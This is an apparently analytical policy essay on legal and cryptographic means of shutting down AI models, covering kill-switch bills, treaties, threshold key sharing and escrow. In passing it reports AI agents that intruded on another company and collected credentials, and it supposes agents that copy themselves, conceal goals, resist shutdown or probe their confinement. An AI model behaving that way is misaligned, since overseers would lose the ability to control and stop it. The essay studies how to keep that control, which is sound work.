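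Even on the sensible reading, the government might have learned of the intrusion too late, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion on 9 July, the day it began, it could have waited until 24 July to report it, five days after its staff began stopping the runs.

Lieu's office also says that the bill deals with the problem behind the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this is doubtful because none of the bill's four grounds for an order clearly fits that case. Researchers had found a way past a model's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and the model had not concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls in the same way again.

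### California, two rival bills and Britain

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in a way to halt the training and every copy the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

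On 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed an executive order on independent oversight of AI companies and a possible kill switch, though the order does not create one. Five days later, he named four experts to advise on the recommendations the order calls for. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists a requirement for companies to develop an emergency shutoff among the proposals "under consideration". Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what to do with the advice.

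Two proposals in Congress would involve the government before a model is released, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

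Approval and shutdown laws differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. An approval law keeps the model unreleased, while a shutdown law lets it keep running. An approval law is therefore worse when officials are slow or overcautious, and a shutdown law is worse when they miss a danger. For open weights, only a decision before release can work.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything), worked on the text with Sobel. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs of several parties. *Lords call for a 'kill switch'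 on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for a similar power as a "vital safety net".

The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the government "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

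This objection is a good one against relying on a British switch for protection against AI in general, but a weaker one against Sobel's amendment, which concerns machines in Britain. If an agent in a data centre near London were attacking hospitals, being able to stop that copy would help even if others existed abroad. The refusal also does not reduce Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that British firms need to reduce that dependence whether or not ministers get a switch.

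On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections would give ministers better warning of an emergency, but they would still lack a dedicated power to end one.

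| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make large companies able to shut models down; allow emergency orders | Introduced in July; not law |
| California's Senate Bill 1047 | Make developers able to halt training and the copies they control | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's executive order | Produce recommendations, possibly including a required shutoff | Signed in September; advisers named |
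| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Put evaluators in companies; allow limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Sobel's amendment | Let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in them | Opposed by the government, so unlikely to pass |

### The case for a public power

Supporters of a public shutdown power start from the claim, which is hard to dispute, that a model can badly hurt people who have no dealings with its developer. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test, and a hospital under attack would have no contract to enforce against whoever ran the attacking agent.

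They also have to show that the company might not stop the model on its own. OpenAI wanted to stop its agents, and most companies would. But a company bears the full cost of a shutdown in lost sales, and often pays for only part of the harm from carrying on. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $200 million, and leaving the model running carries a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the company should stop the model even if that would remove only half the risk, because it would still prevent $500 million in expected damage. But if the company expects to pay for no more than a tenth of the damage, stopping saves it at most $50 million, and it has a reason to wait. Stronger liability laws would reduce this problem, but no company can pay for damage far larger than its own value.

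A government order must also be technically possible to carry out. An order to shut down a hosted model can work, as events in June showed. For published weights, an order can reach some hosts but never all the copies. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* observes that a legal power without the technical means to carry it out is only a declaration. This supports the part of the American bill that requires companies to build and maintain those means, which would be useful even if the government never issued an order.

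Finally, supporters have to show that a written power is better than an improvised one, like the one used in June. A statute can specify who decides, on what grounds and for how long, but officials may use a power more often if it is convenient. A written power is therefore an improvement only if the statute also limits the use of improvised powers, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not.

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is better evidence of public support for requiring companies to be able to stop their models than for giving any particular official the right to order a shutdown.

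### Unclear grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use it, but the other two complaints are valid criticisms of the Act.

Under the bill, concealment and unintended goals are grounds for an order even if they do no harm. For example, a customer-service agent might give needless refunds because training had rewarded it for happy customers. This would meet the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" because the agent would be pursuing a goal its operator had not intended. Fixing the agent's instructions might be a proportionate response, but an unfriendly official would have legal grounds for an order.

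In other cases, the bill would make officials wait too long, because they could issue an order only once an incident "has occurred". If a system was about to cause a catastrophe but had not yet concealed anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own, officials would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This could happen if the system malfunctioned or was following a criminal's instructions.

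The usual reply is to narrow the grounds for an order, but here that would also mean widening them in some respects. An order could require credible evidence that a model is likely to cause deaths or major damage soon, whatever the reason. Concealment would then count as evidence of danger but would not be enough by itself. "Credible" and "soon" leave room for judgement, but a judge can review that judgement more easily than an open-ended claim about a model's intentions.

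### Political abuse

A government that dislikes a company could use a shutdown power to punish it. Judge Lin has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. TechRound warns that a concentrated shutdown power can become a political or commercial weapon, but that spreading it among many bodies may make it useless in an emergency.

Courts are the obvious safeguard against an unlawful shutdown, but under the bill their review would probably come too late to save a company. The company would have to obey the order, then petition the official who had just ruled against it, before it could go to court. The D.C. Circuit, which would review the order, took almost seven months to make its main ruling on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

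A better arrangement would let an official order a shutdown at once, but the order would lapse after a few days, perhaps 72 hours, unless a judge extended it. That would leave time to contain most incidents and make the government show its evidence while the facts were fresh. Court delays would also hurt the government instead of the company, because the order would lapse. The judge might need a technical adviser, and some evidence might have to stay secret. Judges already handle secret evidence in surveillance applications, though they rarely hear from both sides.

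This would not stop every abuse. Three days offline could ruin a product launch or a sale of shares, so a company might promise concessions to avoid it. Requiring published reasons afterwards and compensation for baseless orders would help.

### Hospitals and other dependants

A shutdown also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. In the American bill, the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. But an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could comply without checking which hospitals used the model. Adding the words "and to the harm the order would cause" would require officials to consider those customers.

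Acting in stages would avoid much of the damage of a full shutdown. Officials could first suspend the accounts behind an attack, then disable the capability it used, and stop the whole model only if both steps failed. However, an agent with hidden accounts might survive the first steps.

Fallback systems, such as the older Claude models that stayed available in June, make even a complete shutdown less harmful. A hospital could test its work on a fallback and switch to it during an outage. The fallback would have to be unaffected by the problem that led to the shutdown, and an earlier version from the same family may have the same fault.

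### A new target, or the wrong one

A 2026 *Washington Examiner* article objecting to a shutdown switch is titled *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. A switch could cause a disaster if, for example, attackers got control of it. If thousands of hospitals and power companies used the same model, anyone who could stop it could disrupt all of them at once.

The strength of this objection depends on the design. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out with controls that the company largely needs anyway. CISA would have no direct connection to the company's servers. An attacker would have to forge a convincing order or break into the company. As safeguards, the company could check orders by calling a known number and require two people to approve a broad shutdown. A remote switch built into every chip would be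 much more dangerous. Attackers could also deliberately provoke an incident in the hope that the government would shut down the model their victims used for defence. Graduated orders are the best protection against this, because they leave other customers' access alone.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the attack on Hugging Face steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The timeline partly supports her. Nearly all the delay at OpenAI came before anyone raised the alarm, so a legal power to order a shutdown would have saved little time. Congress could do more about such incidents by requiring better monitoring and a report to the government within hours. A shutdown power could still be useful, because the next operator may be less willing to act than OpenAI was.

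### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Officials who had such a power would still have to decide when to use it. Let *p* be the chance that a feared harm will happen if nobody acts, *H* the size of the harm, *e* the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Ordering one is justified when

p × e × H > C

Suppose that an agent might cause $100 billion in damage, that a shutdown would have a 50% chance of preventing it, and that the shutdown would cost $2 billion. The order is then justified if

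p > 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.04

or 4%. Officials who always acted at exactly 4% would be wrong about 24 times in 25. That may be the right policy for a harm this large, but it would be hard to defend in public after the tenth false alarm. Companies might start to resist orders, and the power might not survive long enough to prevent the real disaster.

A good fallback lowers the threshold for ordering a shutdown. If customers could do 70% of their work on an older model, the cost might drop to $600 million, and the order would be justified above 1.2%. Preparing fallbacks therefore lets officials act earlier and reduces the cost of a mistaken shutdown.

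The rule compares a shutdown only with doing nothing, but there are usually other options. Suppose that suspending the suspicious accounts would cost $20 million and have a 30% chance of preventing the harm. If the chance of harm, *p*, is 5%, a full shutdown passes the test, with an expected gain of $500 million after its cost, but suspending the accounts has an expected gain of $1.48 billion. A full shutdown is 20 percentage points more likely to prevent the harm but costs $1.98 billion more, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above about 10%.

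It also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose investigators need six hours to find out whether the danger is real, and officials then shut the model down only if it is. With *p* still at 5%, waiting is better than an immediate shutdown as long as the chance of preventing the harm is still above 12% after the delay. It probably would be for an agent confined to one building. But an agent copying itself to new machines every minute might be beyond reach by then, so officials should shut it down at once.

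Most importantly, the rule doesn't account for the quality of its numbers. Nobody has a record of similar incidents from which to calculate *p*, and the people who estimate it have competing interests. Officials expect more blame for a disaster than for an outage, while the company loses money from every outage. For human extinction, *H* has no agreed value in dollars, and a large enough figure would justify a shutdown on almost any suspicion. The rule also ignores who bears the loss, so it treats $2 billion in lost advertising the same as $2 billion in cancelled operations. It is most useful for making officials write down their assumptions, so that a judge or a later inquiry can challenge them.

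### A halt by treaty

No national law can stop a model that runs abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the BBC that a British switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligence built in the United States. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese system.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed an international agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, half the number used in the main training stage of the largest K2-Horizon model. Countries would gather their AI chips in registered sites, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. Countries would also ban research that might lead to superintelligence or make the agreement easier to break. Most existing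 models could keep running. The halt would last until developers could show that going further was safe.

Sobel has presented a bill in Parliament to ban the development of superintelligence, as a first step towards international rules. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower action on national security risks. A guest commentary for RUSI argues that Britain is uniquely placed to lead on a prohibition because it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023.

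The main objection is that a country could cheat and gain a decisive lead. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably find today's biggest training runs. But if the computing needed to train an equally capable model kept halving every eight months, a model that now takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the limit in four years. MIRI's answer is that the ban on research should slow that progress, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a new idea in a laboratory. The agreement also requires the two leading powers to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, and neither has shown much sign of that.

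### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an approach in 2025 that needs much less trust. They expect that if a state saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project, because waiting would be more dangerous. It could begin by spying, then covertly corrupt the rival's training runs, and finally attack its power plants or data centres. If each state knows the others can do this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

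The main objection is that states would have to judge one another's progress with poor information. A missile launch is sudden and visible, but AI improves gradually, and the decisive advance might be a new training method that satellites can't detect. A state might attack a harmless project because of a bad intelligence report, or miss the dangerous one. In the decision rule, *p* would be a guess about a secret programme, and *C* would include the chance of a war between nuclear powers.

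Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what would provoke sabotage, making their projects more transparent and building data centres away from cities. These steps would help, but the first two require some of the same cooperation as a treaty. An attack on a data centre would also be more likely to destroy the machines than every copy of the model's weights. A rival with a copy elsewhere could resume work once it found enough chips, and would have a strong reason to hide those chips better.

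## Splitting, escrowing and revoking keys: what cryptography offers

A law about who may run or stop a model works only if people obey it. Cryptography can enforce some of these rules. For example, it can keep a file unreadable until three of five named people agree to open it. The operators of the internet already share control over important keys in this way, and several proposals for protecting AI models borrow their methods.

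### Why holding a key means control

A private key is a secret number, often 256 bits long, that lets its holder sign messages or decrypt them. It has a matching public key, which anyone may know. Software signs a message by combining it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check the signature. If the keys are long enough, no known computer can work out the private key from the public one.

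A bitcoin owner spends her bitcoins by signing an order with her private key. The network checks the signature but not the signer's identity, so a thief who copies the key can spend the money, and an owner who loses it can't. A court may agree that the money is hers, but it can't recover the lost key. Encrypted files are similar, since anyone with the decryption key can read them and nobody else can.

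### Sharing one secret among several people

An owner who keeps only one copy of a key could lose it in a fire, but each extra copy could be stolen. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to reduce both risks by dividing a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it, while any *k* − 1 learn nothing about it. The paper begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

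Shamir's method, called a threshold scheme, needs only one number per person. It uses the fact that two points determine a line, while many lines pass through a single point. To let any two of three people recover a secret, someone chooses a random line whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret, and gives each person a different one of its other points. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, so only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts.

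Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope is 5. Person *x* then gets the share

7 + 5*x* (modulo 17)

| Person | 7 + 5*x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 5 |

If persons 1 and 3 compare shares, they see that the value goes from 12 to 5 in two steps. That is a change of −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so each step adds 5. Going back one step from person 1's share gives the value at *x* = 0, which is 12 − 5 = 7.

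Person 1 can't work out the secret alone. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope would have given her a share of 12, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer wouldn't help. A real scheme uses a prime larger than the secret. For a 256-bit key, that prime has about 78 digits. If three people must agree, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, and in general *k* people need a curve whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1.

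The group can replace its shares without changing the secret by choosing a new curve with the same value at *x* = 0. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a thief can't slowly build up a full set over several years. Some people can also hold more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque, the president could hold three and sign alone.

Shamir's cheque-signing machine briefly assembles the whole key and then destroys it, so an attacker who controls the machine at that moment gets the key. Newer methods avoid this. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes three sites that analyse their data together in encrypted form. Each site keeps its own share of the key, and all three must contribute a partial decryption before the group can read a result, so the complete key never exists. The results differed from an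 unencrypted calculation by less than two trillionths. The approvers' key for an AI model could stay divided in the same way, but the chips would still hold decrypted weights, which would need their own protection.

### Deadlock and capture

If *k* of *n* holders must agree to run a model, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing, because only *k* − 1 are left. For a given *n*, raising *k* makes the model harder to run and easier to block. Shamir recommended choosing *k* and *n* so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. A refusal prevents the next session, but it doesn't interrupt a model that is already running unless the earlier permission expires.

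A threshold scheme can fail by deadlock, when too few holders are available, or by capture, when enough corrupt holders act together. Suppose each of five holders is absent 10% of the time and corrupt 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Holders needed to run | Holders needed to block | Chance of deadlock | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
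| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.00003% |

A single holder would give a 10% chance of deadlock and a 5% chance of capture, and the 3-of-5 rule makes both far less likely. The table's deadlock figures include only deadlocks caused by absence. If corrupt holders also refuse to approve legitimate sessions, the chance of deadlock under the 3-of-5 rule rises to between 2 and 3%.

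These results depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. Five holders who work for the same company can all lose their jobs on the same day, and five in the same country can all receive the same government order. A group that wants the protection in the table has to choose people with different employers, governments and sources of information.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System, the internet's directory, translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that the directory's answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. This key is managed by PTI, part of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out how PTI protects it.

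The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices in guarded facilities. To use it, PTI needs three of seven "crypto officers", none of whom may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that holds the next key in the chain. The policy sets the PIN of every officer's smartcard to 11223344, so the PIN adds no security. The cards stay in safe-deposit boxes inside the facility, and the officers hold the physical keys to the boxes.

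Outsiders also hold the seven shares of a separate key that protects the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five shares. An ordinary signing would be blocked only if five officers were missing, whereas losing three shares would block a rebuild. This makes routine signing easier than rebuilding the key, which is an unusual and more dangerous operation.

Officers usually meet four times a year, and a typical ceremony covers three months of operation, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Everyone present checks each step, and the organisers stream the event live, as Schneier (2020) explains in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*. That safe jammed the day before a ceremony in February 2020, after some participants had already flown in. Staff had to stop the preparations to get it open, and Davies (2020) announced a new time, just over three days after the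 original, in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*. The delay was tolerable because the officers sign well in advance, with a February ceremony normally covering the quarter that begins in April.

The pandemic then kept the officers at home. For the April 2020 ceremony, four of the outside representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who acted for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). This avoided a deadlock, but insiders temporarily held keys that the rules reserve for outsiders. The livestream and the published script made abuse difficult. A similar scheme for AI models would also need an emergency procedure, which would give anyone hoping to take control of a model a reason to cause an emergency.

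### What the approvers at Bybit signed

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from several people, each with a separate key, and the thieves didn't steal any of those keys.

The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but the approvers actually signed an order that replaced the wallet's controlling program, which let the thieves empty it. The approvers' signing devices didn't show the order in a form that made this obvious.

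Bybit's signatures were all genuine, but the approvers weren't independent, because they relied on the same web page. If attackers have a 2% chance of compromising a screen that every approver trusts, the chance of capture is at least 2%, however many approvers there are. In the 3-of-5 example, 2% is about twenty times the chance of capture by corrupt holders.

Each approver therefore needs a separate way to check what a request will do, preferably with software from a different supplier. For an AI model, a request should state which version of the weights will run, with what software and safeguards, on which machines, for how long and for whom. Computers identify most of these things by long strings of digits that mean nothing to a person, so an approver who can't check the strings independently has to trust whoever explains what they stand for.

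### Locking up the weights

Shamir's method could divide a weights file directly, but each share would be as large as the file. It is more practical to encrypt the file once and divide the key, which takes up only 32 bytes. A session would then go like this:

1. The developer stores only an encrypted copy of the weights.
2. The machines that will run the model send a signed report of their hardware and software.
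3. The approvers, say three of five, check the report and the purpose of the session.
4. The key goes to those machines, which decrypt the weights in protected memory.
5. The permission expires after a set time, and the machines erase the key and the weights unless the approvers renew it.

The second and fourth steps need confidential computing. The hardware keeps the weights encrypted in use and can prove to outsiders what software it is running. This proof, called attestation, uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip signs a fingerprint of its loaded software with this key, and the approvers compare that fingerprint with the one they expect. Users must therefore trust the manufacturer, who could produce a valid signature for a false report.

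In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that more than twenty AI and security experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to make AI more secure. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems that companies can use at scale. Chips from different makers lack a common format for attestation. Staff also need ways to investigate an incident without looking inside the protected memory, which is a serious difficulty if the incident involves a misbehaving model.

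Encryption stops people from reading the model file but not from destroying it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which describes a design for small devices, acknowledges that an attacker can still make the model unavailable while it is stored on disk. Anyone who can delete the encrypted files, destroy enough key shares or switch off the machines can stop the model without approval. Backups of the encrypted file reduce this risk and are fairly safe to make because they are useless without the key.

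*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes adding a lock to the model itself, so that a copy taken from protected memory would not work properly without authorisation. Some earlier locks train a model to work only on inputs prepared with a secret key. Such a lock could be a useful second barrier, but a thief with the weights would have unlimited time to retrain the model to remove it.

### A safe that can also run the model

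Even the best confidential computing systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose research on a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as running the model on a given input. This simplicity might let engineers prove mathematically that the device never releases the weights.

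The idea comes from the devices that hold the internet's root key, but a module for AI would be much harder to build, because running a large model takes several powerful AI chips exchanging results, while signing a message takes only a simple circuit. The firms that Gekker and colleagues cite estimate that just developing casings that resist attacks by leading states would take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years away. To be practical, it should slow the model by less than about 10%.

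Cryptographers have designed signatures that don't reveal the key, however many an attacker collects. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a language model, whose answers inevitably reveal something about it. A rival could still train an imitation on those answers even if the module holding the model were perfectly sealed.

Someone would also have to generate, hold and replace the module's own keys. In today's confidential computing, the hardware vendor does this by default. If that were also true of the module, a company such as Nvidia could gain some control over models it neither trained nor owned. Gekker and colleagues call for an early decision on who should manage the keys. A threshold scheme could divide the role among the developer, the vendor and outsiders, but each would need to be able to check what it was approving.

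### The copy that nobody mentioned

All of this works only if no unencrypted copy of the weights exists anywhere else. An engineer with an unencrypted copy on another server can run the model even if the approvers refuse every request.

That condition is hard to meet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that training a large model takes so many teams that many people have access to the weights. It recommends giving people access only while they need it. Encrypting the weights only when the model goes on sale does not protect the many versions saved during training, and Gekker and colleagues note that current work on confidential computing mostly leaves out training.

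A developer can't easily prove that it has met the condition either. Attestation can show an outsider what a particular machine is running, but it can't rule out a copy on another machine. If the developer gave key shares to a foreign government or a court, that holder could block sessions only on the machines it knew about.

The scheme is therefore better at protecting a developer from thieves than at restraining the developer itself. It could still restrain the company's leaders if the staff who handle the weights during training were few, closely watched and willing to report a hidden copy. It has no effect on models with published weights.

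### The Clipper chip

Key escrow means leaving a copy of a key with a third party, who may release it under stated conditions. The US government proposed it for telephone calls in April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented a voluntary programme that would improve privacy while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) explained the government's worry that terrorists and drug dealers could use strong encryption too.

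The Clipper chip encrypted calls with a cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA). Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, which made this a 2-of-2 threshold scheme. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its own key. Police with a wiretap could read the serial number, ask both agencies for their halves, combine them and decrypt the call.

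Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, examined a related device that the NSA had lent him. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls looking for a way to use the cipher without giving the government access. The receiving chip would not work without a valid block, but it checked validity with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts. The receiving chip would then work, but the police would find nothing useful in the fake block.

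Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, and it reached the front page of the *New York Times*. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic objective of secure communications that allowed lawful wiretaps. That was a fair defence for users who didn't tamper with their devices, but the people the police most wanted to wiretap had the most reason to do so. A longer checksum would have made random guessing impractical, but Blaze thinks escrow would still have failed, because the growing store of keys was an attractive target and Clipper needed special hardware when free software could do the same job. The government gave up around 2000.

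Encryption didn't end wiretapping, though police had feared it would. According to figures that Blaze cites, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence. They could usually get the unencrypted words, or the key, from somebody's computer.

### Does the case against escrow apply to AI?

In 2015, the heads of the FBI and the British government called for access to encrypted messages again. Fifteen computer scientists objected, many of whom had written a report on escrow in 1997. The argument of Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, can be set out like this:

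1. Investigators want quick access, so the keys must always be available. Nobody can keep them offline or divide them among several holders.
2. Such keys attract thieves, and one theft could expose everyone's messages.
3. A huge number of developers would have to build access into their products, and the extra complexity would create flaws.
4. Companies would have to keep keys that good practice tells them to delete after use.
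5. Other governments would demand the same access, including some that don't respect the rule of law.
6. So governments should not require it.

Two AI proposals, weight escrow and compulsory shutdown access, look similar. Under weight escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a model and releases it if, for example, the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government cuts off the developer's customers. Compulsory shutdown access would let a government stop a company's model.

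Speed is less of a problem for weight escrow. A customer with a fallback could wait a few days, so the holders can keep their key shares in safes in different countries. Speed matters again for an emergency shutdown, which may have to happen within minutes. But a company could require fewer people to stop a model than to run it, for example by letting any one of five people pause it and requiring three to restart it. The earlier table gives a 23% chance that at least one of the five would be corrupt and could cause an outage, so a pause by one person should expire quickly unless others confirm it.

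Theft is an even greater danger for escrowed weights than for message keys, because nobody can take back a stolen model. An escrow agent can reduce the danger by storing only the encrypted file and leaving the key shares with others. The danger is smaller for shutdown access, because a thief with the password to a remote switch could cause an outage but couldn't copy anything. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't involve a password.

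Complexity was a strong objection in 2015 because access would have had to work across the whole internet. It is a weaker objection to shutting down the most capable hosted models, because only a few companies run them and most of those companies need a way to stop their own systems anyway. It does apply to switches built into millions of chips. Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that the secrecy of wiretaps makes the access mechanism hard to test. A company, by contrast, can rehearse a shutdown openly.

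Developers already keep their weights, so escrow wouldn't normally force them to keep something they would otherwise delete. But a developer that wanted to destroy a dangerous model for good couldn't do it alone if an escrow agent had a copy.

The fifth premise applies in full. If Washington can stop a model that hospitals in many countries use, other governments will ask for the same power. Suppose ten governments could each stop a model worldwide, and each had a 2% chance of abusing that power in a given year. The chance of at least one abuse would be

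1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Limiting each government's power to users or machines on its own territory would contain the damage, though a country that hosts many data centres could still cut off foreign users.

An older objection to Clipper was that criminals had no reason to choose a system that the government had announced it could read. Criminals can likewise avoid a hosted model with a shutdown mechanism by running an open-weight one. A customer running a licensed model on its own machines might also try to fool the check that keeps the model under the developer's control, much as Blaze fooled Clipper's.

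The 2015 argument is therefore strong against giving governments standing copies of the weights or a master switch for chips, but much weaker against requiring companies to be able to stop their own models. Weight escrow falls in between. It makes sense for a model that essential services depend on and that would do limited harm if it leaked, but not for one whose theft could be catastrophic.

### Where the comparison with keys fails

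The owner of a stolen signing key can replace it. ICANN first changed the root key in October 2018, with little disruption, according to ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018). For the second change, it published a new key in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that some systems had trouble and that ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The process is slow because computers all over the world have to accept the new key. They normally check that it stays published for 30 days before accepting it, and ICANN found that more than 95% of those that report their status had accepted it.

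Revoking a signing key works because a signature is useful only if other people accept it. Once they stop trusting the old key, a thief can do nothing with it. But a thief can run a stolen model without anyone's acceptance, so its owner has no way to revoke it. In this respect, weights are more like a secret message than a signing key, because changing the encryption key doesn't help after someone has read the message.

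Model weights are also much larger than keys. Kimi K3's take up about 50 billion times as much space as a 256-bit key. Defenders can slow the theft of a model by limiting outgoing data, while a thief could read a key aloud over the telephone. But a key can stay locked in a safe most of the time. The root key is used for a few hours at a time, about four times a year, whereas a popular model runs day and night on thousands of chips. Three people can't approve each of a million daily requests, but they can approve rarer decisions, such as loading a new version, copying the weights or removing a safeguard.

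A key also does nothing until a person uses it to authorise an action they have chosen, and if the screen displays that action accurately, the approvers know exactly what they are approving. A model working as an agent chooses many of its own actions after the session begins. It might look for flaws in the software that confines it, collect other people's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or try to persuade an approver to extend its time. Approvers who give such a model an hour can't know in advance what it will do, so somebody has to watch the session and be able to end it early.

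## Custody, freezes and cut-offs in finance

Cryptography can divide control over a key among several people, but it can't determine what a company owes the customers whose keys it holds, or when an official may freeze an account. Finance has rules on both, many of them adopted because of large losses. The closest parallels with AI models are in digital currency and international payments, where people often own assets they can use only if a company or a foreign government cooperates.

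### Keeping the key or trusting a custodian

The owner of a bitcoin can keep the key herself (self-custody) or leave the coin with a custodian, such as an exchange, which holds the key and owes her the coin. Self-custody removes the risk that a custodian will refuse to pay her, but it leaves nobody who can correct her mistakes. In 2013, James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, lost a hard drive with the key to about 8,000 bitcoins when it went to a landfill in Newport. In January 2025, a judge rejected his attempt to force the council to let him search for it.

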